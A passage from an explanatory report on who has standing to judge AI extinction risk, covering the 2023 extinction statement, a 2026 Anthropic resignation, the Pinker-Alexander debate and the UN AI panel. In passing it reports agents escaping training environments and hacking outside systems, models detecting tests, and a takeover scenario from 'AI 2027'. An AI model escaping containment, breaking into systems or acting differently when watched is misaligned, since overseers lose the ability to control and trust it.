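Most of the panellists are co-authors of the study, and many work on AI safety or governance. They know the subject well, but people who think the risks are overblown seldom volunteer for three rounds of questions about them. The study therefore can't show what AI researchers in general believe, or whether the panellists agreed because of evidence or because of a shared outlook. An Australian bank paid for the work and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results. These forecasts can be checked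 sooner than the extinction forecasts. By the end of 2030 anyone will be able to count deaths and financial losses, although people will probably still disagree about the damage to democracy.

### Forecasters that aren't human

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI programs with professional forecasters on short-range questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Some papers had reported that AI beat superforecasters, but they tested it on questions that had already been resolved, and information about the answers can leak into such tests. AI systems have improved quickly since mid-2025, so those leads are a poor guide to how the two compare now.

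Estimates of how long AI would take to match top forecasters varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* mentions that the statistician Nate Silver thought it would need 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. A commenter there objected that it is unfair to compare one program with the median of many superforecasters, since combining forecasts gives the median an advantage. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best answer is superforecasters working with AI. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it may be right, because people and programs probably make different mistakes.

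The case for giving superforecasters' views on extinction special weight rests on their record, and a program can build up a record of the same kind. If accuracy about elections and prices is a reason to listen to a person on whether humanity will survive, it is also a reason to listen to an equally accurate program. Many people would refuse to trust an AI system about the danger from AI, partly because the company that built it has money at stake. They might also object that predicting next month's news is poor preparation for judging an event that has never happened, but that objection applies equally to the human forecasters.

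## Warnings of extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity also help build AI. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence warning, and in September 2026 a little-known researcher's resignation set off a worldwide argument. Newspapers and politicians listened largely because the speakers were insiders, although insiders know much more about some parts of the danger than about others.

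### One sentence and its signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Center wanted to show how worried the people who knew the technology best had become.

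The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) relied heavily on its signatories' credentials. It listed people who wrote the standard textbooks, the scientists behind famous systems and the two most cited computer scientists. Such achievements are good evidence that someone can make AI work, but much weaker evidence that they know how it might kill everyone. The release also mentioned professors of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, who were better placed to compare AI with other dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* divided the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock in the second group with Bill Gates and a congressman.

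The sentence was modest and gave no probability, date or mechanism, so two people could sign it even if their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. It also combined a factual claim, that the risk exists, with a judgment about what deserves priority. The press release went further, describing the signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that respected people are worried, but not that the problem is that important. Other respected people disagreed. The release acknowledged that Meta's leaders had not signed, and the missing names included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio.

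### A resignation in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, some of the danger had become real. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a training environment, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. Anthropic also announced that its models had escaped a test and broken into real computer systems.

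On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

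The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that hardly anyone had asked where these claims came from, because everyone assumed that the people making the technology knew best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said that the media too readily believed people from the industry, whether they praised AI or feared it, and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender called for "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies.

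Ball was right to ask about provenance, but his account of the technology was out of date. He wrote that AI's real successes came from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. By December 2026, general-purpose models were writing much of the world's new software and had solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI also objected to the tone of the warnings at an event alongside the General Assembly. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people had long talked as if AI risk either meant everyone dying or didn't matter. According to The Standard, Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts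 still disagree. Barral and Ressa were talking about how to discuss the danger, and their remarks don't show that it is small. Bengio's distinction is more useful because Coxon's warning mixed established knowledge with extrapolation.

### What Coxon saw and what he inferred

Coxon made his claims in the posts and in interviews. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* and Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quote the posts at length. Mills (2026) reported one of the interviews in *Scoop*, and Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarized another.

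| Claim | How he came to make it |
|---|---|
| Models know when someone is testing them | He met this daily at work |
| Executives express fears in private that they soften for the press | He heard them |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | He heard them, and Hubinger agreed in public |
| Companies in a race will cut corners on safety | He inferred it from the pressure to compete, but had not seen Anthropic do it |
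| AI could already be out of control by the end of 2027 | It was his own forecast |

The third claim attracted the most attention, and it is easy to misread. Coxon was a good witness to what people believe, but that testimony doesn't establish whether they are right. Senator Bernie Sanders conflated the two when he said that the people building AI "admit" it could threaten humanity's future, because "admit" implies that they know this rather than merely believe it.

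Coxon also rejected the label of whistleblower. He told the Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what researchers say in private. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. Anyone who took his resignation as evidence of hidden misconduct was inferring something he had not alleged.

His fear came partly from outside his work. He had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a London community of rationalists, many of whom already worried about AI. If many of his colleagues had read the same books before they were hired, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't come from separate observations. Still, he said he changed his mind about staying because of the speed of progress and the growing difficulty of monitoring models. Outsiders can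 check the second reason. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that leading models were becoming harder to oversee.

Hubinger's two remarks also differ in kind. As head of alignment science, he is one of the people best able to say whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but his figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate about the whole world.

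### From the laboratory to extinction

People who build AI systems do know some things about them before anyone else. In late 2023 Coxon tried OpenAI's first reasoning model, then called Q*, long before the public could. A politician who wants to know what next year's systems will do should ask people like him.

But extinction also depends on matters that nobody learns by training models. In "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, one ending has a superintelligent AI cover the land with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. To judge how likely this is, one would need to know at least:

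- whether developers will build a system that far exceeds human ability, and whether it will pursue goals they did not intend (computer science)
- whether a pathogen could spread silently through nearly the whole population and then kill on command (virology and epidemiology)
- whether machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human labour (engineering and economics)
- whether companies or governments would notice and stop it in time (security and politics)

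Suppose that there is an 80% chance of someone building such a system, a 50% chance that it then has dangerous goals, a 50% chance that it is then able to kill everyone, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

These figures are invented to match Hubinger's estimate. An AI researcher could be exactly right about the first two and still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten. If biology and logistics made the third figure 5%, the total would be 1%. The estimate could also be too low, since the total would be 20% if killing everyone were easy for such a system.

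A common reply is that a much cleverer adversary would find a way to cause extinction that no human specialist has thought of, just as a chess champion will beat a beginner who can't predict the champion's moves. This is a reason not to treat a virologist's doubts as proof of safety. But the analogy is limited, because a champion can win by thinking alone, while someone designing a weapon also has to find out whether it works.

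AI researchers who dismiss the danger cross the same boundaries. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers including a Google vice president, argued largely from evolution and economics. They pointed out that less intelligent species have driven more intelligent ones extinct, as when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian. They also argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because AI depends on them for its electricity, chips and cables. They said a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, and each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

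Any doubt about computer scientists' expertise in supply chains applies to their reassurances as much as to their warnings. The reasons they give for reassurance are still worth examining. AI does depend on human labour, and that protects us for as long as it lasts. The argument that people will have chances to intervene assumes that they will notice in time. OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents hacking another company counts against that assumption, though a fully automated mine would be much harder to overlook than a hack.

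### Whose field is AI safety?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has accused sceptics who work in AI of trespass. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he called them "wrong experts". He wrote that most AI researchers do not work on safety, and that knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He was also impatient with the psychologists, web developers and professional atheists who join the debate.

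The charge of trespass is sometimes fair. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* was surprised that the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued about AI for years without seeming to know about instrumental convergence. Pinker had criticized the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". But instrumental convergence requires only that a system have a goal it can't achieve once someone has switched it off. Pinker had answered an argument that informed opponents weren't making, and the commenter could show this without mentioning Pinker's degree. Field's survey suggests that many machine learning researchers could make the same mistake.

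But the charge of epistemic trespass generally presupposes a settled field. Although Yampolskiy compares safety researchers to oncologists, nobody has observed a superintelligence, and he concedes that the evidence is weaker and that nobody can yet test such systems. He still defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and finds that consensus mainly among AI safety researchers and the signatories of open letters. People often take up safety research because they are already worried, so their agreement partly reflects who joins the field.

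Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and sorted sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a sceptical argument that is correct. The same method would have favoured the sceptics in 2009, when a panel of experts convened by the main American association for AI research was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and large-scale loss of control.

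Hubinger admits that there is no plan, but a field can have knowledge without one, just as doctors understood many diseases before they could cure them. AI safety researchers have findings about existing models, including how they behave in tests, and a machine learning researcher who hasn't read that work is a novice on it. But by Ballantyne's definition an expert must have enough evidence to answer reliably, so there may be no experts yet on questions about systems that don't exist.

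Pinker has made the opposite charge. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and the history of technology. If the question is hybridized, he and Yampolskiy can both be right about what the other side is missing.

### Two outsiders on machine intelligence

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped write "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter. Neither man builds AI, so neither could ask readers to accept his claims on his authority alone.

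Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He said that any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores across very different tests. He also recalled a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

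Alexander's best evidence was Pinker's record. In 2022 some models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but they did. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, using an average of three hours of computing for each. Another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reported that Pinker has admitted he underestimated language models. Readers without training in computer science can see that Alexander won this part of the argument.

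But mathematicians don't need experiments, and a computer can check a proof. The results are therefore little evidence for or against Pinker's other claim, that intelligence is limited by what a system can learn from the world. An AI building a new pathogen or an automated factory would have to try things, wait and correct its mistakes. It might work much faster than people, but biologists and engineers are better placed than mathematicians to judge how much faster. A system's high ability also doesn't determine what it would try to do.

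Alexander's and Pinker's estimates are harder to judge on their content. Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). He has a point, because nobody has a reliable method for calculating them. But he is also making an estimate, without a number, when he calls most of the doomsday scenarios preposterous. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) remarked that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away, but the passage he quoted from the forecast dates the killing to mid-2030.

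Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins noted that both think the technology is dangerous and should be regulated, but not banned.

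### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Critics asked whether the 2023 statement was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product might destroy the world implies that it is powerful. The editors of *Nature* argued that year that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion was reasonable.

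In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the fear. They also pointed out that many of the statement's signatories were academics and others without the executives' interests. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they have an interest too.

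Companies can also profit from reassurance. Yampolskiy compares AI developers to the tobacco companies that denied for years that cigarettes cause cancer. Jensen Huang, who called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, runs Nvidia. Nvidia sells AI companies the chips they need, and it would lose a great deal if governments stopped those companies from training larger models. Barral and Agüera y Arcas work for Google. If Anthropic's interests are a reason to discount Hubinger's warning, Nvidia's and Google's interests are also a reason to discount the reassurances of Huang, Barral and Agüera y Arcas.

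Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. Frightening people about AI could raise the value of those shares by attracting investors, or lower it by leading to a pause. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so his shares are a poor guide to his honesty.

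Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is easier to interpret than the remark about 10%, and deserves more trust, because the earlier remark could conceivably be taken as advertising for a powerful product. A company that markets itself as the careful one gains nothing when its head of alignment makes such an admission just before a share sale.

Some supporters of faster AI development saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies. He sought advice from people in the AI safety community, and some of them helped spread his posts. This may explain why the posts reached so many people, but it has no bearing on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. If a speaker has an interest in a claim, that is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is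 true.

### How much proof a warning needs

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the two sides should not have to meet the same standard of proof. His principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Courts already treat errors unequally, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Emergency rooms make the opposite trade-off, admitting many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack.

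Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials were appalled at the advice, the engineers' managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price acknowledges that Boisjoly and his colleagues had a clearer claim to expertise than today's AI researchers do, since they had helped design the part that failed.

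His principle follows from comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that a precaution would do as much harm as 8,000 deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and would certainly prevent human extinction. With eight billion people alive, it is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above:

8,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in a million

Someone who wants the precaution has to show only that the risk is probably higher than one in a million, but ignoring the danger requires showing that it is lower, which is extremely hard to do for a technology that nobody has built yet. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" but give no figure. Even the superforecasters of 2022, the less worried group, put the risk by 2100 far above one in a million. Price therefore distrusts confident dismissals even from experts in AI, unless they have allowed for the chance that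 they are wrong.

The obvious objection is that this could justify any alarm. Anyone can invent a disaster, claim it would kill everyone, and demand that others prove it impossible. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint when they compare fear of AI to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs every other consideration. Price calls the objection reasonable, but replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are far from tiny.

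This reply only partly works. A crank can claim a high probability as easily as a low one, so the size of the claimed probability doesn't screen out cranks. Relying on the speakers' expertise also brings back the dispute that the low standard of proof seemed to avoid, because critics doubt that AI researchers are experts on extinction.

The principle is more convincing as a rule about what to investigate. Walter Wagner's fear that a collider might destroy the Earth was worth checking until physicists produced good theoretical reasons to dismiss it. Nobody has produced comparably good reasons to dismiss the danger from AI, so it is worth investigating further. That doesn't mean the danger is large, since being unable to rule it out is different from having evidence for it.

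Precautions can also fail or backfire. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. If they are right, a company that stopped alone might leave more reckless developers in the lead, and Price's principle would count against stopping too. Coxon wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

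Inspecting laboratories costs little, so even a small risk can justify it. A worldwide ban might delay treatments for millions of sick people. The case for a ban therefore depends much more on whether the risk is closer to one in 10 or one in 10,000, and on how much of that risk the ban would remove.

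## Who sits on the bodies that govern AI

Governments that want to know how dangerous AI is, or how much danger to accept, must choose whom to ask. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and AI companies have turned to scientists, executives, trustees, auditors and small groups of ordinary citizens. Most of these people can only advise, and hardly anyone has asked them what level of risk is acceptable.

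The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is the most international of these bodies. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments that a danger is growing but cannot tell them to ban the technology behind it. They must also leave out military AI, including autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command, both of which bear on existential risk.

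The members present their report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules.

### Forty seats, 2,600 applicants

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the panel's 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the cultural agency UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*). Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men. He had to look for expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and sexes, and pick no more than two people with the same nationality or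 employer.

The General Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer also quotes an American representative, Lovelace, who said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The objection about ceding authority seems misplaced, because the panel has no authority over anyone. The objection about transparency is stronger, because UN officials did all the screening and governments voted only on the finished list.

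Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said that he had close links with Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a narrower role, managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but he also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

Most of the panel's 40 members are computer scientists. The others include a philosopher of technology, an expert on children's rights online, two physicists and a former physician who now runs digital health projects. This mix is good for studying what AI does to schools, hospitals and newspapers, but less suited to judging whether AI could cause human extinction, since none of the UN's short profiles mentions virology, military strategy or supply chains. The panel may consult outside experts informally, which is roughly the collaboration Ballantyne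 recommends to trespassers, but its members would have to realize they needed help.

The geographic balance also depends on whether members are counted by nationality or by employer. The UN lists two members as American, but at least ten work for American universities or companies, including a Senegalese and a Latvian scientist, both at Princeton. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). These four probably bring both early knowledge of new systems and their employers' interest in avoiding restrictions.

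On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The rules required one co-chair from a developed country (Canada) and one from a developing country (the Philippines), but two computer scientists could have met that requirement. Bengio knows how AI systems learn, and Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler, knows how false information affects a country's politics. Each is an outsider on the other's subject, but that matters less for a chair, who has to run a fair process, than for the sole author of a report.

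Bengio is a more debatable choice because he had already signed the 2023 warning about extinction. The city manager who picked the Cambridge board would have excluded him for taking a side. But excluding everyone with a public view on AI risk would also exclude many of the people who have studied it most. Both chairs have since asked for calmer language about the danger, The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

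### How close governments should be

Governments designing the panel readily agreed to protect it from technology companies, but they argued over whether to protect it from government influence. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that the bloc wanted governments to have more influence over nominations and a loose link to the panel through which they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

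Where AI experts work probably explains much of this. Rich countries have most of the leading laboratories and well-funded universities, so they could expect their researchers to do well if members were chosen on merit, and had little need for diplomats to speak for them. A country with few AI researchers may have only its diplomats to insist that the panel study places with unreliable electricity, or languages with little text online. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, sought a say based on their stake in AI, asking for their "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs it. The European Union's speaker defended epistemic standing, calling scientific independence essential to the panel's legitimacy.

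The outcome was much closer to what the richer countries wanted. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees and the Assembly appointed the members, but governments have no formal role in what the panel writes. The UN says its own officials can't review or approve the findings either.

On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, but governments help decide which questions it examines, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call that approval the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. But a minister also can't easily dismiss a summary that the minister's own delegation approved. No government has committed itself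 to the AI panel's reports in this way.

Speed is a good argument for the newer design. The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. On that schedule, scientists who began a report on AI in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, would be publishing it about now.

The founding resolution also contains very little about how the panel should work. According to Oweke, governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague text. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. When the panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, Tucker and colleagues complained that it presented a smooth consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". This would be a serious fault for extinction risk, where forecasters disagree widely, because readers would learn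 only what all 40 people could accept, not how far apart they were.

### Declared and undeclared interests

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 25 September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

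That answer is consistent with the panel's rules, which require candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest but don't forbid them. Guterres had told the members at their first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep their advice impartial (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). But the public needs to see a declaration to judge whether a tie is trivial or serious. In July, Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It contained no declarations of members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

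Ties to donors are hard to interpret. A donor who owns part of an AI company may hope for reassuring findings, while one who funds safety research may expect alarming ones, and some donors do both.

Bengio's work for the British government presents a related problem. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), Bengio chaired a government-commissioned report on AI safety, sat on the advisory board of a research funding programme, and led a project funded by that programme. Kahl objects that each role may be properly managed without anyone showing that they have checked how the roles fit together. Such overlaps are likely to become more common because governments keep asking the same few eminent people for help.

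Stricter membership rules would solve only part of this. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticizes developers for testing their own systems, but relies heavily on developers' data for its claims about what AI can do. If the panel replaced all four of its members who work for technology companies, it would still depend on those companies' data.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and could propose principles or vote on other people's. The researchers trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, reports that the two lists overlapped by roughly 50%, and that the public put more emphasis on impartiality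 and accessibility. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the other model and did equally well on language and reasoning.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave. Abiri complains that it never mentions the exercise and incorporates none of its lessons. Anthropic did say in 2024 that it had taken a principle on disability rights from the exercise for Claude 3, but the company chose which principle to take. Abiri thinks that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent without giving it any democratic authority, and objects that a team in San Francisco set Claude's values for people in dozens of countries. Consulting a thousand Americans would only partly remedy that. The participants also voted on short statements without hearing witnesses, so the exercise was closer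 to an opinion poll than to a citizens' assembly.

Other groups have deliberated more but had less influence. In November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where ministers and company heads met. Recruiters selected the panel's 11 members to reflect the population. The members went to public events around the summit, questioned speakers, and called for a global body to govern AI and a bigger role for citizens in decisions. They had no formal part in the summit, and no government had promised to act on their recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on AI in Europe, but the European Parliament passed the AI Act before they had finished.

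### Trustees, auditors and chief executives

Anthropic has also given outsiders some power over the company. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial interest in the company who could elect a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees for their experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

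The trustees can replace directors, which is more power than the UN panel or any citizens' panel on AI has had. But they can't approve or forbid a particular model, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent. The trustees also don't represent anybody. They base their claim to the role on having good judgment and owning no shares, which makes them well placed to resist investors but gives them no right to accept a risk for the public.

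The auditors promised by the White House have a narrower job. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

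AI companies will hire their own auditors, which can create a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing its books and $27 million for other work, which gave it strong reasons to keep Enron happy. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then made independent directors responsible for choosing auditors and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Even a fully independent auditor could only check whether an AI company had followed its own safety rules, and those rules might permit too much risk.

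The UN itself has helped create a body led partly by the industry. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel. Benioff says the commission brings together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities".

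| Who sits | Who appoints them | What they may decide | Kind of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel: 40 experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The content of its own reports | Epistemic |
| AI for Good commission: executives, heads of state and officials | The UN and its telecommunication agency convene it | Nothing binding | Epistemic for the builders, stake-based for the politicians |
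| Anthropic's public exercise: about 1,000 Americans | Researchers, who recruited a representative sample | The rules for one experimental model | Stake-based |
| Belgian citizens' panel: 60 residents | A lottery | Recommendations only | Stake-based |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust: five trustees | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Who fills some seats on the company's board | Epistemic |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies they audit | Whether controls meet a standard still to come | Epistemic |

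None of these bodies selects members for their experience of being harmed by AI, although people wrongly denied a benefit or accused of fraud by an algorithm could describe what went wrong.

### Leaving it to experts

On questions of fact, a panel of only experts can work quickly and spot a bad benchmark or a flawed study that most lay people would miss. It runs into trouble when a question only looks factual.

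The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* was that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Scientists can say how strong the evidence is and when it is likely to improve. Whether to act before then depends on whether it is worse to restrict a safe technology or to permit a deadly one, which is partly a value judgment.

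McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes a similar point about the panel's economic advice. The members warn that a few firms in a few countries control most of AI's inputs, but they also favour AI's rapid spread to poorer countries, which McNeil thinks would deepen those countries' dependence on the same firms. He argues that choosing what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, however balanced the evidence. So even if its factual findings are unbiased, the panel can't give governments everything they want from it and remain "strictly scientific", as Guterres described its mandate.

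### Mixing everyone together

One response is to put every kind of claimant on the same body. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes including seven groups: technical practitioners, academics, democratic representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. They would share binding authority, including vetoes, over high-risk uses of AI, but would have only a consultative role for low-risk uses.

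Vetoes make agreement hard to reach. If each of the seven groups had a 90% chance of approving a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would approve it is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

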